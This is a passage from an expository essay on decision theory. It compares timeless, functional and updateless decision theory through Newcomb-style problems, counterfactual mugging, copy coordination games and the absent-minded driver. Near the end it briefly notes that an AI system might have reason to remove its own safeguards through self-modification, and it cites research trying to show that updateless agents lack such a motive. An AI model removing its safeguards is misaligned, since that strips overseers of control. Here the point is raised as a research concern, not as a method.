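Louie, one of Yudkowsky's characters, follows procedure X. If he knows this, he knows that he has the gene, and he compares an 89% chance of dying if he chews with a 99% chance if he doesn't. If he instead thinks he is equally likely to be running E or X, setting X's output to "chew" gives a risk of 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%, because people without the gene run E and still avoid gum. Setting it to "avoid" gives 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%, so X should return "chew". A CDT agent with the same uncertainty also chews, but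 she puts the risk at 48.5%, because her surgery sets her act to chewing whether or not she has the gene.

The graph also suggests what is wrong with the evidential argument against chewing gum. Someone who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that procedure X returns "avoid" for her and "chew" for every other carrier. If it returned "avoid" for all of them, the whole population would avoid gum, and avoiding it would be no evidence about anyone's genes. On this account, EDT makes the same mistake here as CDT does in Newcomb's problem, by letting one computation have two outputs. This is an attractive answer to Nozick's question about how the two problems differ, but it relies on Yudkowsky's assumption that the gene works by changing people's decision procedures.

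Yudkowsky and Soares analyse the smoking version similarly. In their model, the lesion determines whether a person enjoys smoking, and so which of two decision functions she runs. For the function that people with the lesion run, smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability of having the lesion. But they call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers stop using it, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. An EDT agent would also have to be unaware that she lives among people who make decisions differently from her.

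### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein draw the graphs for two copies in a prisoner's dilemma. They use them to explain updateless decision theory, but the surgery is the same as in TDT. In CDT's graph, each player's move has an arrow to the payoff, and nothing connects the moves to each other. The logical graph adds a parent for both:

```
output of the shared program  → first player's move, second player's move
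both moves                    → payoff
```

When both players in a prisoner's dilemma run the same program, a TDT agent works out what would follow from setting that program's output. This changes both players' moves, so the agent cooperates. A CDT agent considers setting only its own move, which leaves the other player's unchanged, so it defects.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. The graph then needs a source of randomness with an arrow to the opponent's move. The expected payoff is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, she should defect if the opponent matches her less than 75% of the time.

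### Where does the graph come from?

In each of these examples, someone who already understood the problem drew the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares inadvertently show that the agent's decision depends on how it is drawn. They point out that an EDT or CDT agent can use the same model for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion by changing labels such as "prediction" to "cancer". An agent who follows their functional decision theory needs a new graph, because the output of her decision function has an arrow to the prediction but not to the cancer. That arrow is the reason she can take one box and still smoke, so a theory that does not explain when to draw it is missing its most important part.

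Yudkowsky said from the start that he did not know how to build the graph in some cases. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists several, including computations that are only loosely correlated and computations that reason about each other without running an exact simulation. In a comment on the same post, Dai described a game in which TDT agents would rather send a CDT program to play for them.

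Timeless decision theory can easily handle a predictor whose program provably returns the same output as the agent's, because one node can then represent both. But suppose Andy is in a room with green walls, and the predictor has simulated him in rooms of every other colour and found that he takes one box 999 times out of 1,000. Yudkowsky says we would reasonably expect the real Andy to take one box too. Strictly speaking, though, the simulations and the real Andy are different computations, because their inputs differ.

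For imperfect predictions like this one, Yudkowsky suggests drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, with a suitable probability of error. The arrow points that way because changing Andy's computation would change the predictor's simulation, but changing the simulation would not affect Andy. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and says he would abandon it if it led an agent to imagine a situation that the agent could know to be inconsistent.

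He also doubts that causal graphs are the right tool for mathematical facts. If A tends to cause B, B tends to cause C, and C tends to cause D, someone who knows only that A happened can learn more about D by finding out whether C happened. But if A logically implies B, B implies C, and C implies D, someone who knows A can already prove D, and learning C adds nothing. The paper doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to the outputs of unknown computations, beyond suggesting that one could ask a mathematician. It also postpones a formal statement of the whole algorithm, to which Yudkowsky wanted to add further steps, and never gives one.

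He defends TDT by arguing that CDT has a similar gap. Causal decision theorists usually take their counterfactuals as given, and the stories in philosophical problems supply the causal structure. But the gap in TDT is wider. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and that they know of no comparable method for logical dependence.

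Soares and Fallenstein show how hard it would be to find one. A very detailed model of the world would describe molecules, not algorithms, so the agent would have to work out which molecules were running its own program, even if a copy was written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Finding every copy would not be enough. The opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time at least refers to the agent directly, but other programs might be correlated with it without referring to it, or might rely on a poor model of it. A complete theory would have to specify how each possible output of the agent's program affects all of them.

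Functional decision theory does not fill this gap. Yudkowsky and Soares first considered a general operator that would take any logical sentence and update the agent's model to a situation in which that sentence was true. They could not see how to define it, so they made the graph an input to the theory and reused Pearl's do operator. Their formula is easiest to understand next to the one for CDT:

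CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is the expected value, V is the utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, P is its probability distribution and G is its graph. FDT(P, G, x) is the node for what the decision function returns when given those three inputs. A CDT agent sets its act and conditions on *x*, while an FDT agent uses *x* only to select which node to set. A TDT agent sets a logical node, as an FDT agent does, but still conditions on its observations, as a CDT agent does. Conditioning on them loses the agent money in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin and rewards the agent on one result only if the agent would have paid on the other.

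Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the structure of logical dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they aren't sure Pearl's framework can accommodate it. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may be false, and people often notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account. An agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction would change if its own decision function returned something else. These points give some reason to think rough methods can work, but they don't show that there is a correct answer for those methods to approximate.

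Soares and Fallenstein point out that the environment is itself an algorithm, like Nesov's world programs. If an agent had a general way to work out what its output implied about other algorithms, it could apply that method directly to the environment. It might then not need the graph, because it wouldn't have to find its copies and draw arrows to them first.

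## How does updateless decision theory work out the consequences?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not use a causal graph. Dai's algorithm starts from a list of programs that might describe the world, and works out how each would run for each output the agent's own program might give. It keeps all these programs in the calculation whatever the agent observes, which is why UDT and timeless decision theory (TDT) give different answers to some problems.

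### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the programmer gives the agent program, S, a utility function U and a list of the world programs it cares about (P1, P2, P3 and so on).

The utility function U takes one execution history for each program, ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, and returns a number that measures how much the agent wants the programs to run that way. E1 is the complete record of what program P1 does when it runs. If P1 simulates a universe, E1 includes everything that ever happens in that universe.

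When S receives its data, X, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a possible output Y.
2. Its mathematical intuition module gives a probability to each combination of histories, supposing that S returns Y on input X. Dai calls this distribution P_Y.
3. It multiplies the probability of each combination by its utility and adds up the results.
4. It does the same for every other possible output, then returns the one with the highest total.

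In symbols, S returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

P_Y is a probability distribution even when the world programs contain no randomness, because S can't trace everything that follows from its output and has to guess how some of the programs will run. Dai described a brute-force search through every possible output only to keep the explanation simple. That search would take far too long in practice, and Dai expected a real program to do something cleverer.

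### Probability or caring?

An agent usually doesn't know which program describes its universe. P_Y doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it only concerns how the programs run. Dai puts it into the agent's preferences instead. If what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its utility function can take this form:

U = w1 × U1(E1) + w2 × U2(E2) + …

Dai treats the weights w1, w2 and so on as a probability distribution over the programs. But w1 could equally measure how much the agent cares about what happens in P1. Only the product of weight and utility affects the decision, so a gain of 10 units in a program with weight 0.2 counts as much as a gain of 5 units in a program with weight 0.4.

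Dai recommends as the default setting the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse", in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. The caring interpretation is hard to avoid in this setting, because if P1 and P2 both exist, w1 can't be the probability that P1 is real and P2 isn't.

The general form of U also allows preferences that no set of weights can express. For example, someone might badly want humanity to survive in at least one of two worlds, but care much less about whether it survives in both. The value of survival in one world then depends on whether humanity survives in the other.

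### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced the problem that best shows what this algorithm does differently. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. The agent had no chance to commit itself in advance and will never meet Omega again. (Nesov had Omega ask for the money on tails; Dai's version, used here, swaps the two.)

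Dai wrote the problem as a program. In slightly simplified form, it is:

```
P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is "heads" and S("heads") is "give $100":
        subtract 100 from balance
    if coin is "tails" and Omega_Predict(S, "heads") is "give $100":
        add 10000 to balance
```

The agent gives a weight of one half to the run with heads and one half to the run with tails, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

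| S("heads") returns | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "give $100" | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| anything else | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So the agent pays. The difference of 4,950 is the expected gain that Nesov calculated. The agent knows the coin landed heads, since "heads" is its input, but the sum still includes the run with tails because that run's result depends on what S returns when the input is "heads".

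The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Let *r* be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and *s* the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Then:

Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*r*) = 50 + 5,000*r*

Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*s*) = 100 + 5,000*s*

Paying is better whenever *r* − *s* is greater than 0.01, that is, whenever it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. If Omega is right 60% of the time whatever the agent does, paying is worth 3,050 and refusing 2,100. If the prediction has nothing to do with S, *r* equals *s* and the agent should keep its money.

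The mathematical intuition module has to supply *r* and *s*. To do this, it must estimate from the code of `Omega_Predict`, which Dai didn't write out, how closely its result follows S. In UDT, the module replaces the arrow that someone has to draw by hand in TDT.

### Why the other theories refuse

A TDT agent also knows that its output affects Omega's prediction. But it has already conditioned on its observations, so it gives tails a probability of zero and the prediction no longer matters. Paying would leave it with a balance of 0 and refusing with a balance of 100, so it refuses. CDT and EDT agents refuse for the same reason.

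A few weeks before Dai's post, Yudkowsky had listed this among the problems he couldn't solve, in a version where Omega asks for $1,000 and might have given $1,000,000. He was sure the agent should pay, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. He could say informally that the agent should decide as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, but he had no general algorithm for doing so.

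LessWrong's older wiki page *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer "undefined" and mentions Yudkowsky's argument for paying when the offer will be repeated. Repetition changes the problem, because a CDT agent also has a reason to pay if paying now makes Omega more generous next time. In the one-off case, an agent that conditions on the result of the coin flip refuses to pay.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that CDT and EDT agents also change their minds during the scenario. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A CDT agent who can commit herself before the scan will agree to pay, because the commitment affects the simulation. Asked after the scan, she refuses, even if she hasn't yet learned how the coin landed. An EDT agent agrees until she learns that it landed heads, and then refuses. A UDT agent gives the same answer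 throughout. CDT and EDT agents can also pay if they think they might be the simulation, because their answer could then still win the $10,000.

### Should the agent pay?

Nesov admitted that handing over the money looks absurd, because the coin has landed and the agent will never see the $10,000. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in almost all parallel worlds, so that the agent can't justify paying by pointing to other versions of itself who get rich.

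One reply to Nesov defends paying by imagining the other result. Omega says that it would have given the agent $10,000, but its simulation showed that the agent would have refused to pay. Anyone who heard this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, which means paying when the coin lands heads. Another reader objects that the coin didn't land that way, and that paying now cannot improve the odds. They disagree about whether the agent should still give weight to a possibility that it knows didn't happen, not about the arithmetic.

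In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) defends giving weight to the run with heads on philosophical grounds. If there is no difference in principle between a person and an automaton that works in the same way, then Omega's simulation is another place where the agent makes this decision. And if every result of a random event happens in some parallel universe, the run with heads is as real as the run with tails. Someone who accepts both premises can treat the problem as one choice made in two places, with a loss of $100 in one and a gain of $10,000 in the other. But Nesov's stipulation about the coin rules out the second premise, so the argument works for his version only if the agent also cares about worlds that don't exist.

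A different objection uses a second predictor, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to any agent that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise Omega. An agent that pays can expect $4,950 × (1 − *p*) on average, and one that refuses can expect $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Someone could invent rewards for almost any behaviour, so the agent's answer depends on the weights it initially gives to the possible situations.

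A UDT agent keeps those weights even after it has met Omega, so if it began with a weight of one half on No-mega, it will refuse Omega's request. One commenter thought this was obviously wrong and asked why anyone would use an old probability instead of a current one. Defenders reply that there is no more reason to expect No-mega than its mirror image, which rewards agents that pay, so the two should roughly cancel out. That is reasonable for imaginary predictors, but it makes UDT depend heavily on sensible starting weights.

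### Drawing balls from an urn

Dai argues that in ordinary situations an agent that never updates makes the same decisions as one that does. Some world programs never call S with input X and don't depend on what it returns. S can ignore these programs when choosing its output for X, because they add the same amount to the total whichever output it chooses. An agent that updates in the usual Bayesian way sets their weights to zero and scales up the others until they add up to one. This multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, so it doesn't change which output is best.

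Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The program draws the balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, S receives the list of colours drawn so far and must give the probability that the next ball will be red. S's score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, so the best possible score is zero and a confident mistake gets a large negative score.

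There are 3,628,800 orders in which the balls can come out, and the agent gives them equal weight. Suppose the first ball is red, so the input is the one-item list "red". Half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of these and white in the other 1,008,000. If S returns *p* on this input, the part of its total score that depends on *p* is:

806,400 × log *p* + 1,008,000 × log(1 − *p*)

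This is highest when *p* = 806,400 / 1,814,400, or 4/9. A Bayesian gets the same answer by noticing that four of the nine remaining balls are red. The UDT agent's calculation still includes the orders that begin with a white ball, but S never receives the input "red" in those orders, so they don't affect *p*.

In Dai's printed sample run, the first five balls were red, red, white, white and red, and S's predicted probabilities of red were 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7 and 1/2. The last three balls were white, and S gave red a probability of zero for each. The total score was about −7.98. These predictions would give the same total for any order of colours, because the 252 possible sequences are equally likely and log2(1/252) is about −7.98.

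S could deduce the rule behind these predictions. Dai also suggested a cruder method, in which S generates many random functions from lists of colours to predictions and keeps the one with the best average score. This method compares complete policies rather than single outputs, and Dai later revised the theory so that the agent always compares policies.

The only important difference between the urn and the mugging is that no part of the urn program predicts what S would have said after a different draw. If some part did, and the program paid out accordingly, the orders that begin with a white ball could affect the best answer after a red one, and the UDT agent might give a different answer from the Bayesian prediction.

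### The problems Dai left open

Dai said in 2009 that the algorithm requires solving two open problems. The first is how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so it can't describe an agent that is 60% confident about what `Omega_Predict` will return. The second is how to handle the agent's uncertainty about its own program. The agent may need to know what S would return on other inputs in order to choose well on this one, and it can't run S to find out.

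Even good probabilities for mathematical facts would not define what "supposing that S returns Y" means when S will in fact return something else. LessWrong's page describes the original UDT as EDT without the observations, meaning that the agent conditions on its choice, as an EDT agent does, but not on what it has seen. The page also quotes Nate Soares, who recalled that Dai was holding out for a method based on conditioning rather than on the surgery in Yudkowsky's graphs.

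Conditioning brings back the worry about the chewing-gum problem, since a choice could be evidence about the genes that shaped the program. AlephNeil argued that a UDT agent would smoke in the smoking version of the problem. On this account, the lesion can affect the choice only by partly determining the agent's source code in advance, but UDT treats that code as entirely the agent's to decide, so it ignores the correlation. One reader who otherwise praised the summary thought that this way of getting the right answer "seems like cheating". It does look like an extra assumption, because the definition of P_Y doesn't specify which correlations to discard.

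The other open problem is how to turn preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Dai's examples avoid this problem by including a variable for exactly what the agent wants, such as `balance` or the score. A program that simulated our universe particle by particle would have no variable for money. A programmer would have to specify which patterns of particles count as $100, or as a happy person. They would have to do this for every world program on the list, including those whose physics is nothing like ours.

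Both problems are hardest in the Level IV multiverse. The agent would need probabilities for statements from every area of mathematics, and its utility function would have to rank collections of such statements. The agent would try to "optimize" the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions, as far as it could reason about them.

### What Dai has said since

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists seven major problems, most of them "wide open", and Dai is no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track. Dai worked on these problems before mostly leaving decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to make progress in it. Several of the seven concern competition and bargaining between agents, but three directly concern the 2009 algorithm.

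One problem is how to define the "supposing" in P_Y, and whether any definition leads to sensible decisions. Another concerns indexical values, which are preferences about one's own place in the world, such as wanting *me* to be well off rather than someone exactly like me elsewhere. Dai's utility function takes complete histories of programs and can't mark one part of a history as "me", so it can't represent a person who sees the coin land heads and cares only about her own money. Dai says that UDT avoids conflicts over such values only by assuming that the agent has none, although humans seem to have them. This makes it harder to translate human preferences into such a utility function, and it may explain why many people don't feel inclined to pay Omega.

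The remaining problem is that humans don't know their own source code. The algorithm treats the link between an agent's decision and a prediction as a mathematical question about S, so a person can't write that question down. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asked why so many LessWrong users are confident that a decision is the output of an algorithm. Dai replied with a stronger form of the argument made to Nesov in 2012, that reasoning from source code had seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. But Dai didn't know how to apply the idea to humans, and took this as a reason to suspect it might be wrong. DiGiovanni answered that "decision" may simply be a vague concept. A person can still ask what she would expect if her brain went through the process she calls deciding, which is a form of EDT and doesn't require knowing her source code.

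In November 2025, Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* listed UDT among the ideas whose difficulties Dai had tried to make clear to other people. The following March, Dai discussed UDT again in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post that argues for giving up expected utility. The axiom requires that mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, not reverse a person's preference between them. Dai recalled that UDT grew partly out of noticing in 2009 that the axiom fails for uncertainty about one's own place in the world, and that Nesov had extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty.

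This is why the algorithm allows U to rank whole combinations of histories and doesn't require a weighted sum. It still averages over P_Y, which assumes that maximising expected utility is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Dai called this a "temporary placeholder" in 2009, and wrote in the 2026 comment that, as far as Dai knew, nobody had found a replacement yet.

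## Does the agent choose one action or a whole policy?

Dai's 2009 algorithm, now called UDT1, looks for the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing outputs this way would also produce the best *policy*, a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs, but in February 2010 described a simple game in which it doesn't.

### Two copies that need to act differently

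Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees only its own number and has to choose A or B without communicating. If they choose different letters, each gets $10. If they choose the same letter, they get nothing.

A copy running UDT1 has to work out what its output on input 1 implies about the same program's output on input 2. If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If instead choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, and choosing B implies that it chooses A, both options are worth $10. The first copy then has no reason to prefer either option, so it might as well choose A. The other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

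Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares whole policies:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If they both choose the third row, each looks up its number, and copy 1 returns A while copy 2 returns B.

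McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the sum that UDT1 maximises on input X as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

UDT1.1 instead finds the mapping *f* with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and then returns f(X). E stands for Dai's ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, and M is the mathematical intuition module's probability for it, which Dai wrote as P_Y. Since X doesn't appear in the second formula, the agent can choose its policy before it receives any input. In the copying game, if U adds up the two copies' winnings, the policies in the last two rows have an expected utility of 20 and the others have 0.

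McAllister pointed out in discussion that UDT1 can also win this game if the module M has suitable values. If those values assume that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B, each copy will conclude that it should make that choice. Nesov thought this was cheating, because the module is supposed to be a general method for working out what follows from an output, so a programmer can't solve one game by other means and then fill in the module's answers for it.

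The fault doesn't depend on a tie. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *q* that its other choice is green, whatever it does now. UDT1 then values green at 10*q* and red at 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red if *q* is below one third. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly and presses green both times. UDT1 would also press green both times if the agent couldn't tell the two occasions apart, because its input would be the same and a single output would determine both presses.

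Dai concluded that if logical correlation isn't always enough to coordinate two copies that want the same thing, it probably won't be enough to produce a fair outcome among agents with different code and different preferences.

### How many policies are there?

An agent with *m* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs has *k*ᵐ policies. The copying game has only four, but the number grows extremely fast when an agent acts repeatedly and remembers what it has seen. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, once before seeing anything and again after each observation, and each observation has two possible values. If it acts three times, it has to plan for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies. If it acts five times, there are 31 histories and over two billion policies. If it acts ten times, there are 1,023 histories and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies, whereas UDT1 would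 compare only two actions each time it acts.

*UDT1.01*, a post on turning UDT into a usable algorithm, argues that there is no general shortcut to checking every policy. For any policy, someone could invent an environment that rewards an agent for following exactly that policy and punishes any departure from it. A search that skipped some policies might miss the only good one. To avoid checking them all, the agent has to assume that its environment is not like this.

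### Not updating is a separate idea

UDT departs from CDT in two ways that are easy to confuse. The agent chooses a logical output instead of a physical act, and it chooses without first updating on what it has observed. Someone could accept either idea and reject the other:

| Theory | What the agent chooses | Does it update first? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | A physical act | Yes |
| TDT | The output of its computation | Yes |
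| UDT1 | The output for its current input | No |
| UDT1.1 | A mapping from all inputs to outputs | No |

A TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Conversely, a causal decision theorist could plan her whole life in advance, never revise the plan, and still take both boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who bases the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. No plan she makes after birth can causally affect the prediction, so by causal standards the best plan is to take both boxes.

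According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, TDT suits problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent does given the observations it actually receives. By not updating on those observations, an agent that follows an updateless theory can also handle problems in which the payoff depends on what it would have done given different ones.

An updateless agent still needs a way to work out what would happen if it had a given policy. Commenters on *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* discuss two versions of UDT, one that conditions on the policy and one that uses logical counterfactuals. One commenter warns that "just use logical counterfactuals" is harder advice to follow than it sounds. Choosing whole policies fixes the coordination problem but leaves open how to define M.

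### Can an agent that updates get the same results?

Perhaps an agent could update and still follow the best policy if she has the right beliefs about where she is. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might wonder whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation of her. If she thinks these are equally likely, one-boxing has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box and a 50% chance of costing her $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a CDT agent should then value one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing.

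The standard example of this kind of reasoning is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver reaches up to two junctions that look identical, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If she continues with probability *p* at each junction, her expected utility is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is 2/3.

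Suppose she has adopted that policy and now reaches a junction. She always reaches the first junction, and she reaches the second two thirds of the time. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she weights each position by how often she expects to be in it, so she assigns probability 3/5 to the first junction and 2/5 to the second. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If she continues at the first junction and then follows her policy, she can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If she continues at the second, she gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so a CDT agent with these beliefs has no reason to abandon the policy.

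Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this result for agents without memory, in environments where predictors work by running copies of the agent. Any policy that is best in advance is then also consistent with CDT and SIA. Caspar Oesterheld found a similar result for EDT with the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which the agent divides the probability of each possible history among her positions in it. Demski concluded that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA, and UDT1 were equivalent.

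Dai showed that they don't, by changing the driver's payoffs. Leaving at the first junction is now worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so she should always continue. But if she is a CDT agent whose policy is always to leave, she is certain that she is at the first junction. If she continued, she would expect to leave at the second and get 0, so she leaves now and gets 1. Always leaving therefore passes the same test as always continuing.

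Dai ranked the theories by how well they coordinate an agent's choices. CDT with SIA can fail to coordinate choices even when they follow the same observation. EDT with SSA can coordinate those, but not choices that follow different observations. UDT1 can probably coordinate some of the latter, and others need UDT1.1. Demski accepted the correction.

The driver's expected utility in Dai's version is 1 − *p* + 2*p*². It falls from 1 at *p* = 0 to 0.875 at *p* = 0.25, then rises to 2 at *p* = 1. A driver who always leaves is therefore at a local maximum, where any slight change of policy lowers expected utility. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that, in such games generally, the policies that satisfy CDT with SIA-style beliefs are exactly those that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum.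 A local maximum meets these conditions even if another policy is better, so always leaving satisfies CDT with these beliefs.

CDT partly makes up for this weakness because its solutions are generally easier to find than EDT's, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) draws this conclusion after extending the comparison to several players. Tewolde and colleagues found that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, and so is finding a policy that satisfies EDT with SSA-style beliefs. If the agent never meets the same situation twice in one history, the CDT and EDT solutions are the same.

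All this assumes that other people's predictions come from exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues also consider looser connections, such as a twin who reasons similarly. If the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy, some self-locating beliefs make the best policy acceptable to CDT. But if it jumps abruptly, there may be no reasonable beliefs that do. The right beliefs can often justify the best policy to an agent that updates, but they don't guarantee that the agent will find it.

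### Why stick to a policy after seeing the coin?

The main argument for choosing policies is that it keeps an agent consistent over time. CDT and EDT agents would agree in advance to pay Omega but refuse when the time comes. LessWrong compares this *dynamic inconsistency* to people who keep snoozing their alarms. An agent that foresees the problem has a reason to bind its later self or rewrite its own code.

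*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* formulates a consistency principle on which a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at every step. The plan to pay Omega violates this principle for CDT and EDT agents, because they could rationally choose it in advance but couldn't rationally carry it out. A UDT1.1 agent satisfies the principle because it judges each step by the plan that step belongs to.

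*UDT1.01* also discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, where sticking to the policy is much easier to accept. Omega finds someone stranded in the desert and will drive her to town only if it predicts that she will pay $10,000 on arrival. Once she is in town, paying gets her nothing, so an agent who considers only what she can still affect would refuse. Omega would foresee this refusal and leave her to die in the desert.

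The objection to choosing a whole policy is that a rational person shouldn't ignore what she already knows. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises it against functional decision theory, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see a million dollars in one box. Under the theory, she should leave the $1,000 in the other box, because if the theory recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have left the large one empty. Schwarz complains that this makes what she can see irrelevant. She and the hitchhiker have at least benefited from being the kind of person who follows the policy, whereas the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging is $100 poorer and has gained nothing.

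Demski and colleagues agree that paying is a "pure loss" from the point of view of an agent that has updated. They suggest thinking of UDT as utilitarianism among one's possible selves, in which one self gives up a little so that another can have much more. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps UDT's recommendations but defends them as cooperation with one's past self, similar to keeping a promise. It regards such cooperation as a consideration outside decision theory.

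That seems a fair description of what the agent gives up, but Nesov stipulated that the agent had no chance to commit itself, so it has no promise to keep. The argument from consistency gives a good reason to become an updateless agent, or to build one, before any coins have landed. It gives someone who has always updated, and has just learned that she lost, much less reason to pay.

### Which probabilities should the agent use?

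How good a policy is depends on the probabilities the agent used to choose it. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which a policy of paying $10 if a coin lands heads can earn the agent $100 if it lands tails. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

In Version A, Omega's reward after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads *given the practice tosses it actually saw*. If the chance of heads is *h*, paying costs 10*h* on average and gains 100(1 − *h*), so the agent should pay when *h* is below 10/11. After eight practice tosses that all landed heads, *h* is 9/10 and the agent should pay. After nine, *h* is 10/11 and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten, *h* is 11/12 and the agent should refuse.

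In Version B, the chance of the reward equals the total probability that the agent would pay, taken over all the practice results it might have seen. If a practice result has a prior probability of *r*, agreeing to pay after it adds *r* to that chance. Since tails has a prior probability of one half, this is worth 0.5 × 100*r* = 50*r*, while the expected cost is at most 10*r*. The agent should therefore pay no matter which result it sees, even twenty heads in a row.

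A UDT1.1 agent makes both choices with the same prior. It acts as if it had updated on the practice tosses in Version A, because Omega takes them into account, but not in Version B, because Omega averages over them. This partly answers the worry that an updateless agent must ignore good evidence.

Choosing a whole policy doesn't help if the prior is bad. *UDT1.01* argues that UDT1.1 hides much of the difficulty in the prior, which has to specify how every environment would respond to every policy. An ordinary learner would gather that information gradually, but UDT1.1 includes it all in the description of the problem without explaining where it came from. Demski and colleagues add that an agent's beliefs before it has had time to think may be almost arbitrary, so it is questionable to let them govern everything it does later.

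### Would an updateless agent keep its own design?

If dynamic inconsistency gives agents a reason to rewrite themselves, updateless agents should have no such reason. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this, partly because safeguards in an AI system do little good if the system has a reason to remove them. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

Their theorem for UDT1.1 assumes only *policy fairness*, which means that a policy's value depends on how the agent ends up behaving, not on whether it modified itself to get there. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. The two must be equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it could be indifferent.

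One objection to UDT1.1 is that the agent settles everything in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. UDT1 is a better model of real agents, which have to do new thinking when they reach a new situation.

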